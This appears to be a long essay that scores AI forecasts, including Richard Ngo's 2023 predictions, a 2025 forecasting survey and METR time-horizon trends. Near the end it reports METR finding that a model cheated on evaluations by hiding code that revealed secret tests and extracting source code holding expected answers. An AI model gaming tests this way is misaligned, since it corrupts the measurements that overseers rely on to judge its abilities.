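A Brier score shows what is at stake in the answer. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better:

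| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (traders in November 2025) | 0.29² = 0.08 | 0.71² = 0.50 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% (one value consistent with Ngo's "above 50%") | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The traders look skilled if the answer is no and worse than a coin toss if it is yes. But they were betting under Manifold's rules, so scoring them on a looser reading of Ngo's sentence would be unfair.

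### Looser and stricter readings

Other Manifold questions had different requirements. For *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*, a model only had to be able to turn a written specification into a working program of at least 2,000 lines, and the question's creator promised to be extremely generous to the AI. *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself* was more demanding, because an AI had to build and maintain a full web application. Its market probability for 2025 was 4%, though only four people had traded.

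| Reading of the app prediction | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can't program gets a working app by describing it and asking for fixes | True | True |
| An agent builds a complete simple app from one request, without help | True less than half the time | True for many simple apps |
| The agent also releases the app, and people do only what a store's rules reserve for them | No documented case | Done once, with a very simple app |
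| The agent then maintains the app for months without supervision | No documented case | No documented case |

On the loosest reading, what the forecast describes is now routine for some people. The journalist Casey Newton, who is not a programmer, told Replit's chief executive in 2026 about having two apps on a Mac that came from "typing into a box". People can still disagree about whether a forecast of this kind concerns ability or use. A trader raised this question about the Manifold market *AI will commonly be used to code simple apps*, arguing that most simple app ideas already exist and that people will always find it easier to search for an app than to have AI make one.

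Ngo's prediction narrowly missed its deadline if it is read fairly strictly, as his wording supports. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could build whole apps by itself but failed more often than it succeeded. The first well-documented release by an agent, the breathing app in Apple's store, used a model from early 2026. A reader could fairly call the prediction correct if a few successes were enough and putting an app at a web address counted as distribution.

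A forecaster can avoid some of this trouble by writing down the easy and hard versions in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five areas, including video and mathematics. For each area, it lists one task that the author thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance.

### One-day apps from one-hour systems

Ngo's scale classed "developing new apps" as a one-day task, but Ngo expected only 1-hour AGI by about 2025. The gap is wider in Ngo's reply to Kokotajlo in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, where Ngo started from one second in 2023 and guessed that t, the length of task AI could handle, would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, AI would have reached 68 seconds by the end of 2025 and would not reach an hour until 2028.

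Ngo called this rate a rough ballpark and was open to doubling or halving it after more careful study. If t grew tenfold every nine months, it would have reached 77 minutes by the deadline, which fits the post's estimate for 1-hour AGI but is well short of a day.

Software was ahead of most other work. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, cites a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the deadline. METR later revised this to 5 hours 20 minutes.

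An agent with that horizon would still complete about 44% of eight-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as fast as METR found for Opus 4.6. Those tasks could easily include building some kinds of app, so AI could build them long before it could do *most* one-day tasks. Ngo's intuition about apps was therefore better than the growth rate in the comments, which was much too slow for software.

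### The rest of the list

The table gives a verdict on each prediction. Most of them depend on how one reads the wording, and the harder cases follow.

| Ngo's prediction | At the deadline, December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level situational awareness | True in a narrow sense, probably false in full | More likely true than false |
| Better multi-step plans than any human | Unclear | Unclear |
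| Better than most peer reviewers | Probably true | Probably true |
| Designing, coding and distributing whole apps | Partly true | True for simple apps |
| Beating any human at any ten-minute computer task | False | Probably false |
| Award-winning stories and publishable books | Partly true | Partly true |
| Coherent five-minute films | False unless people may assemble them | Unclear |
| Passing the 2023 replication tests | Probably true | Probably true |
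| Romance with and attachment to chatbots | Probably true | Probably true |
| Unplanned cooperation | Probably true | Probably true |

### Ten-minute computer tasks

Only one item on the list has a clear public result. Manifold's market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved no on January 17, 2026. Traders had expected this, putting the chance of a yes at 25% in January 2025 and 14% in August.

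The question's creator had planned to invite counterexamples and judge them personally. Manifold users counted as typical office workers unless they had an unusual skill. Scheduling a meeting by email and finding data on deaths by age in Cambodia were valid tasks, but making a video call while pretending to be in the office was not. One programmer had spent five or ten minutes making table filters save automatically, which required knowing the company's code. The creator agreed that such a task would count.

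The prediction was extremely demanding because one good counterexample was enough to resolve it as no. In 2024, one trader pointed out that the best models completed about half of a set of METR tasks lasting 4 to 15 minutes. That figure is an average across tasks, while Ngo's wording depends on the task where AI does worst.

Ngo's phrase "any human" makes the prediction even harder to meet. A commenter on Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks* gave the example of typing a best guess at where the US president is now, since some people know the answer. Another trader on Manifold noted that "typical" limits only the choice of task. Once a task qualifies, the AI has to beat everyone at it, including specialists. The question stood at 41% in September 2024.

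The OSWorld benchmark compares AI with average human performance on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best agents completed about 45% in mid-2025, and Anthropic reported about 66% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. AI was therefore close to the human average on these tasks at the deadline, but it still failed about a third of them and was nowhere near beating any human on any task.

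Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* explains why this is compatible with long time horizons. METR measures its horizons on software tasks at a 50% success rate. An office usually needs much higher reliability, and AI can be much worse at other kinds of work, so many real tasks shorter than an hour may still need a person. Naam's figures for research work at OpenAI suggest that the gap had not closed by late 2026.

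### Peer review

Peer reviewers are researchers who judge whether a paper deserves publication. In May 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 70% chance to *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, and the figure reached 73% in August.

The question's creator, Jacob Pfau, planned to settle it by asking Ngo in January 2026 how AI compared with the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Ngo would say separately whether readers preferred AI reviews in a blind comparison and whether AI was better at spotting important errors. If the two answers differed, the question would resolve at 50%. If Ngo declined to answer, Pfau would use a personal estimate. Neither Ngo's answer nor the outcome seems to be public.

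One trader objected that most of the value of peer review comes from catching the few papers that look good but have a serious flaw. An airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right but useless. Pfau replied that Ngo had said only "most peer reviewers", so the fair comparison was with ordinary reviews of ordinary papers. Many such reviews are poor. After a quick look at reviews of papers that ICLR had rejected in 2024, Pfau estimated that more than a tenth of the reviews made no substantial comment on the content.

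Ngo had suggested a test for each side of this argument. Senior reviewers could rate three anonymous reviews for helpfulness, or researchers could check whether AI or human reviews better helped a reader find a known flaw.

Conferences had started to use AI reviews widely by the deadline. AAAI, another large AI conference, used AI systems in addition to human reviewers to review all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. This suggests organizers found the AI reviews useful, but not that they trusted AI to replace people.

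There is also evidence that AI reviews are unreliable. Anand S (2026), in *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?*, analyzed a Stanford conference where three AI systems each reviewed all 315 papers. The systems disagreed widely with each other. Human reviewers often disagree too, so this doesn't show that AI is worse than the median reviewer, but at least some of the systems must often have been wrong.

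Another problem with comparisons to human reviews is that a model may have seen a paper's published review during training. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* plans to address this in the project's next phase by using papers whose human evaluations are not yet public. It also cites work noting that most data on peer review come from computer science. The prediction was probably true for the helpfulness of an ordinary review in computer science, but the case is weaker for catching rare, serious errors.

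### Stories, books and films

Almost any prize would satisfy "award-winning short stories". In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won a second-tier prize in a provincial science fiction contest with a story that AI had generated from dozens of prompts. That qualifies, but most readers of the list probably did not have in mind a minor award for a story with this much human guidance.

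"Publishable" could mean good enough for a publisher to accept, or just good enough to sell online. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, which was about the New York Times bestseller list, resolved no on January 1, 2026, but few publishable books become bestsellers. A question listed alongside Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book* is more useful evidence. In April 2026, its traders gave AI a 75% chance of being able to write a passable novel before 2028, so they evidently did not think it could yet. But Ngo wrote "books", and a competent practical guide would be much easier to produce than a novel.

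A comment on *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) proposes a test for AI-written novels. Entrants would submit a fully automated system, and the organizers would run it, spend at least $1,000 on generating a novel, and release the result for readers to judge. This would prevent a human editor from secretly improving the book.

Ngo first predicted 20-minute films, then cut the length to five minutes but was still unsure. The leading video generators of late 2025 produced clips of well under a minute, so someone had to choose the clips and join them into a story. Why Try AI's *My 7 AI Predictions for 2025* (December 2025) found no major movie with scenes made entirely by text-to-video tools. An amateur could assemble a coherent five-minute film from AI clips, but the prediction missed if "generate" means producing the whole film from a request.

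The longer version still looks some way off. The blogger Scott Alexander asks in *Markets by Scott Alexander* whether an AI will be able to generate a full, high-quality movie from a prompt in early 2028. Traders put the chance at 32% in June 2026.

### Attachment, plans, replication and cooperation

Ngo predicted that 5% of American adults, or about 13 million people, would report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and that 1% would report a strong emotional attachment. In early 2025 the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University reported a survey in which 19% of American adults said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Some may have tried it only once, but the total would reach 5% if about a quarter of them did it again. It is less certain whether 1% would report a strong attachment, because people differ in what they would call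 strong.

Usage data are a poor substitute for surveying people. MaxR's 2021 Metaculus question on the size of such services, *Romantic AI companion customers by 2025*, resolved as ambiguous. Alexander's version for 2028 sets a threshold of 350,000 Americans who talk at least weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion. In June 2026, traders gave that an 87% chance. The threshold is much lower than Ngo's, but it requires a continuing relationship, while Ngo's first threshold requires only a few past conversations.

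The prediction about plans caused arguments from the start, so Ngo added the example that AI would write better business plans than any individual person could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. Averaging across businesses favors AI, because no consultant knows mining, banking and retail equally well. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, and it would be hard to score, since a company can follow only one plan at a time. In November 2026, METR found that none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations were useful. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but it covers only one specialized kind of plan.

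Ngo also did not think written plans were worth much. The best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust. An AI could therefore write the best plan for a shop and still run it badly, as Claude did in Anthropic's office in 2025.

By late 2025, agents could do most of the kinds of work in ARC's 2023 replication tests, such as finding information online and setting up software on a rented server, so the prediction that they would pass those tests probably came true.

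Ngo's example of cooperation was several AIs in a shared environment writing a 1,000-line function together. The agents in AI Village worked together on games and a newsletter in 2025, and Cursor's agents divided up the work of writing a whole browser soon after the deadline. But Ngo specified that the AIs must have had no training in working together. Companies don't publish enough about how they train their models for outsiders to check this, and people had designed many of the rules Cursor's agents used to cooperate.

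### How many came true

A commenter asked Ngo to revisit the predictions in light of METR's work, but Ngo does not seem to have published an assessment. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), jessicata's yearly review, does not cover the list. It found that the forecasts about 2025 it examined had mostly overestimated AI.

By the verdicts above, four of Ngo's ten predictions were probably true at the deadline, three were partly true, two were false and one was unclear. Counting the partly true and unclear ones as half each gives a total of six, which is about what one would expect from ten predictions each held with somewhat more than 50% confidence.

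Six of the ten predictions came true and four failed. A forecaster who gave every item 60% would get an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from giving each 50%. Someone who thought the list far-fetched in 2023 and gave each item 10% would get 0.49. The list was much closer to the truth than such a dismissal, though Ngo gave every item the same credence and so did not show which predictions were safest. Faster progress in AI makes nearly all ten outcomes more likely, so they are weaker evidence about Ngo's skill than ten unrelated forecasts would be.

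### What people would still do better

Ngo expected the best humans to still be better than AI at the end of 2025 at making scientific breakthroughs, carrying out plans over several days, writing novels and doing typical manual labor. He was right about all four. Kokotajlo had replied in 2023 that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do whatever was left, except perhaps manual labor, which might take a year or two longer.

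Mathematics has changed the most since the deadline, and Ngo's exception for new theorems no longer holds. As he predicted, AI had proved some new theorems by the deadline, but none were famous. In a forecast included in Jessicata's review, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. djbinder's "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

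There is much less evidence that AI can make major discoveries by itself in experimental fields than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check most scientific results. Scientific American describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes a general topic, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes a paper. One of its papers passed peer review, but it was ordinary research rather than a breakthrough.

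The exception for plans over several days has also weakened. The work on Navier–Stokes lasted almost four days, and the agents that translated Bun worked for 11 days, though Sumner kept correcting their instructions. Ngo had expected coherent work over multiple days in 2029 or 2030, which now looks too late for projects with good automatic checks. His forecast may still prove right for work like running a shop.

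People still seem to be better than AI at writing novels, where a model has no automatic way to check whether a chapter is good. They are further ahead at manual labor, and had to stock the shelves even in the shops that Claude managed.

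## Forecasting surveys and trend extrapolations, scored

Ngo gave one rough probability for ten predictions, and scoring most of them depends on how one reads the wording. Other forecasters have given numbers for outcomes that someone was going to measure anyway, such as benchmark scores or METR's time horizons. These forecasts are much easier to score, but most concern what AI can do in tests.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

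At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast the following year. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Of the participants, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. The group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

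| Question about the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
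| OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | It did |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are less impressive than they look, because some participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. o3 immediately raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%, so those participants had already seen more than half of the year's rise on both. Cotra, who answered about a week before the announcement, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and still finished third out of 421.

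The forecasters were too optimistic only about SWE-bench, and flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty problems could explain it, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implies that at least 16% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those problems and solved all the others would score at most 84%, below the median forecast.

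The forecasters underestimated Cybench scores by 20 points. Some of those who explained their answers had assumed that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing results that might make their models look dangerous.

### Why effects in the world were harder to forecast

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

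Epoch AI's main explanation for the difference is that forecasters had less good data on AI's effects than on benchmark scores. A benchmark also has a maximum score, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress can't be very far off, but revenue has no such limit. AI companies also work directly on raising benchmark scores, while how much customers pay or voters worry depends on many other people's decisions.

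The question about model autonomy sounds closest to Ngo's app prediction, but it was about a company's assessment of risk. OpenAI's safety framework rated models in several areas, including how well they could improve themselves or avoid being shut down. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Both ratings rose, as did the one for autonomy. The median forecasts for the three have an average Brier score of

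(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters clearly did worse here than on the benchmarks. Forecasts about a company's own ratings also depend on whether the company keeps using them. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from the framework in April 2025, so nobody could score that question.

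The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. "Timelines" means how soon someone expects AI to match or surpass people at nearly everything. Most of the survey fits this remark, but revenue grew faster than even this optimistic group of forecasters expected, which shows that forecasters can underestimate usefulness as well as overestimate it.

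### Short and long timelines

Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those with longer timelines. The group with longer timelines scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over how closely benchmarks track progress toward AI that can do everything, which a survey about benchmarks can't settle.

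It is also hard to tell two growth rates apart after only a year. If one person expects the length of tasks AI can do to double every seven months and another expects it to double every five, their forecasts for the end of the year differ by a factor of about 1.6. The 95% interval for a single model's horizon is usually wider than that. The AI Digest's results are therefore good evidence that informed people can forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but they provide almost no evidence about whose long-range view is right.

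### Superforecasters and academic experts

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put questions about AI to experts on various risks and to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. Four of the AI questions had answers by the summer of 2025. Three were about benchmarks, and the fourth was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

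Averaged over the four questions, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI. Both groups also had a harder task than the AI Digest's participants, because they were forecasting three years ahead instead of one.

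Epoch AI cites a similar result from biology, a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work. None of these questions tested whether an AI system could carry out a long project by itself. The institute asks its newer panel of AI experts mainly about 2027 and later, so few of the panel's forecasts can be scored yet.

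These groups were too cautious, while jessicata's review of predictions about 2025 found mostly the opposite. This is probably because a review of public predictions picks up bold claims that attracted attention, while a survey also includes people who expected nothing dramatic and would never have published a prediction.

### Ngo's steady growth and Kokotajlo's acceleration

In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo used the t-AGI scale to estimate that coherent work over multiple days was six or seven years away. Ngo rounded a day to 10,000 seconds, which is four tenfold steps from the one-second level of 2023. At a year and a half per step, that takes six years, and Ngo allowed a little more for multiple days.

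Tenfold growth takes 3.32 doublings, so Ngo's guess corresponds to a doubling time of 18 / 3.32 = 5.4 months.

Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. He put both views in a table, filling in Ngo's numbers himself and rounding them to about a fivefold increase each year.

| Year | Ngo's view, in Kokotajlo's version | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
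| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinity |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds | |

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for expecting acceleration. First, an AI system that had become very good at all half-hour tasks would already have most of the skills needed for much longer ones, so it would need only a little more training to manage them. Second, such a system could do part of the work of AI research, so the next system would arrive sooner and do more of that work.

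The first reason was part of a wider dispute about what it takes to train AI for long tasks. Kokotajlo thought that Cotra and others expected such training to require a great deal of practice on long tasks, which uses much more computing power. By Kokotajlo's rough account, they thought that training an AGI with 2020 methods would take around 10^36 calculations, ten million times the 10^29 that Kokotajlo thought might be enough.

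Kokotajlo admitted that the two views would be hard to tell apart until it was almost too late to matter. In 2025 they differ by a factor of four, which is less than the uncertainty about where AI stood at the start. He planned to watch for signs that AI was speeding up its own development, but expected Ngo to measure the growth rate and assume it would continue.

### How the guesses compare with METR's record

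METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an increase of about 205 times in 35 months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. The 95% intervals for both models are wide. The doubling time is about six months using the endpoints that give the slowest growth, and about three months using those that give the fastest.

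Ngo's 5.4 months falls inside that range. At Ngo's rate the horizon would have grown about 85-fold in the same period, so Ngo underestimated the growth by a factor of about 2.4. That is close for a guess that Ngo called "very haphazard" and made two years before METR published any horizons.

Ngo's forecast was much further off on the length of the time horizon than on its growth rate. Starting from one second, his line reaches about 85 seconds by February 2026, about 1/500 of Opus 4.6's horizon. Almost all of that gap was there at the start, because METR's figure for GPT-4 is 210 times Ngo's one second.

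But METR's horizons are based on passing software tasks half the time, while Ngo's t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and software is among the fields where AI does best.

Suppose a system's horizon is 12 hours in software, two hours in law, ten minutes in design, one minute in operating desktop programs and ten seconds in judging whether a joke will offend someone. If these five fields made up all mental work, and reaching the horizon counted as matching the experts, the system would be about a ten-minute AGI, because ten minutes is the longest time at which it matches experts in most of the fields. The result would be the same if its software horizon were only ten minutes.

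Nobody has measured t-AGI directly, because that would require a representative sample of all cognitive tasks. One commenter on Ngo's post suggested having a language model list the tasks. Without such a measurement, one second may still have been a reasonable starting point for t-AGI, even though it was far too low for software. The growth rates are easier to compare, because METR found similar doubling times in several other fields.

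The closest thing to a check on the level is Naam's estimate, from ordinary work, that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes (720 seconds) on the company's research tasks in the autumn of 2026. That falls between the 100 seconds in Ngo's column for that year and the 2,000 in Kokotajlo's. The comparison is loose because the tasks come from one company and one kind of work, but they are much less tidy than METR's.

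### Whether growth has accelerated

METR's doubling time is much shorter for recent models than for all models since 2019, which looks like the acceleration Kokotajlo expected. But Nguyen and Fithian found that models cross the range between 2 and 30 minutes unusually easily, and some of the speed-up comes from that range.

Growth in the horizon seems to have sped up even if the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is left out. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, doubling about every seven months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, it rose from one hour to twelve, doubling about every 97 days. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ends of the two Claude models' intervals that imply the slowest growth give a doubling time of about 220 days, which is no acceleration.

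The growth rate can also increase without continuing to rise. Kokotajlo's column requires a rate that keeps rising, because it reaches infinity within a few years, as a hyperbola does. In March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models released since 2019 much better than a hyperbola did, but most of the evidence for a speed-up came later.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its task set in January 2026, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning. A company could increase its spending on computing power for reinforcement learning very quickly while this was a small part of its computing budget, but once it makes up a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

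That argument leaves out Kokotajlo's second reason, AI that speeds up research. The best evidence for it is METR's November 2026 judgment that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, a coauthor, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. In 2023 Kokotajlo had written "infinity" next to 2027, so after some years of later estimates, the forecast is almost back to where it was then.

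METR's assessment supports the forecast's mechanism better than its date. AI can double the pace of research at one company without starting a runaway process, especially while people still choose the goals.

### Greenblatt and Schrittwieser

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expected a steadier pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without the big jump that had seemed possible in January. An eight-hour horizon by August would have been such a jump, but METR had just measured GPT-5's at a little over two hours.

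Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to double around every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. GPT-5 has a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's current task set. At that rate, the best model six months later should have reached about seven and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve, so Greenblatt's rate looks somewhat slow, though seven and a half hours is inside METR's interval for that model. Even if the doubling time had lengthened to 170 days after Opus 4.6, agents would reach two working weeks in the spring of 2027, more than half a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

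Greenblatt was explicit about the disagreement with Kokotajlo, which is unusual, so both can be scored later. They disagree about how likely it is that longer tasks will stop requiring new skills, making horizons double every 85 days on average, instead of every 170, before AI can do one-month tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt gave this a 10% to 15% chance and thought Kokotajlo would give it about 35%. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, which is close to the 85-day threshold. That favors Kokotajlo somewhat, but a faster pace could have other causes, such as more spending on reinforcement learning, and AI is still well short of doing one-month tasks reliably.

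Greenblatt also lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. One reason was that even after AI could reliably do one-month benchmark tasks, it would need more time, probably over a year, to take over research engineering. The start of 2029 is still two years away. The growth of time horizons since the forecast has weakened the argument that progress is slow, but not the argument that benchmarks differ from real research.

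Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended the same trend in a September 2025 post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026.

The first prediction came true early if it means a 50% horizon of eight hours. Opus 4.6 probably passed that in February, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in May. The prediction looks much weaker if it means that AI can do a full day's work reliably, because the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. An employer who gave Opus 4.6 day-long tasks could expect it to fail about half of them, even with instructions as clear as METR's.

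Whether the second prediction holds depends on the test. Schrittwieser relied on an OpenAI benchmark of separate, clearly described office tasks, on which the best models of 2025 were already close to professionals. In July 2026, the best agent matched the professional on 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. With less than a month left, the prediction looks wrong for whole jobs that a client would pay for, but at least defensible for short, well-defined office tasks.

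### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra noted that METR probably couldn't measure anything that long. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as they had since 2019, the result would be slightly under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

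Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

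The table shows what different growth rates imply for December 31, 2026, starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early February.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's original trend since 2019 | 36 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's forecast | 46 hours |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 68 hours |
| 110 days | Tenfold growth a year | 96 hours |
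| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 156 hours |

Even the slowest of these gives a longer horizon than Cotra's January median, which implies a doubling time of almost eleven months. The March forecast of more than 100 hours is at the fast end, since it requires a doubling time of about 107 days or less. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 when only private tasks are used, and starting from 7 hours would lower every figure in the last column by about 40%.

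A large error in measuring the length of tasks that agents can complete changes the forecast date by relatively little. Kwa and colleagues made this point in 2025 when they predicted that in under a decade agents would independently complete a large fraction of software tasks that take days or weeks, even if all the paper's measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would move the date by less than two years if task length doubles every seven months, or by about 14 months at the recent pace of 131 days per doubling.

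Cotra's choice of starting trend was sensible, but it failed because one new model made it outdated within weeks. A forecast based on the trend since 2024 would have been closer in this case. But that trend drew on few models and included the easy stretch of tasks, so a careful forecaster had good reasons not to trust it in January.

Some of Cotra's other predictions for 2026 depend less on METR. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September far exceeded that standard. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, a leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. That still looks very unlikely in 2026.

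### Why the latest forecasts are hard to check

METR's measurements since May can't show whether Cotra's March estimate is right. In June, METR (2026) tried to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR judged it roughly on trend. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

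Later that month, cheating spoiled another measurement. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how many of these attempts METR detected and how it scored them, so anyone predicting the horizon METR will report is also predicting how METR will treat cheating.

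METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a task that involved training a small language model quickly and cheaply, and on information from Anthropic. It considered the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Naam's reconstruction from other benchmarks is a rough alternative, and it gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. If their 50% horizons are four to six times as long, as they were for earlier models, they would be 107 to 160 hours, long enough to make Cotra's revised forecast correct. But this estimate is itself an extrapolation, so it can't confirm another one. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should help to measure the strongest models' horizons, though timing experts on those tasks would be slow and expensive.

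## Predictions by companies, scenario writers and critics

Company leaders, scenario writers and critics choose what to predict and how precisely to word it, so their forecasts take more work to score than those from surveys, where everyone answers the same questions. They also tend to predict what AI will do in practice, such as hold down a job, which no benchmark measures.

### Altman and Zuckerberg on 2025

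In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, soon gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of tasks for agents.

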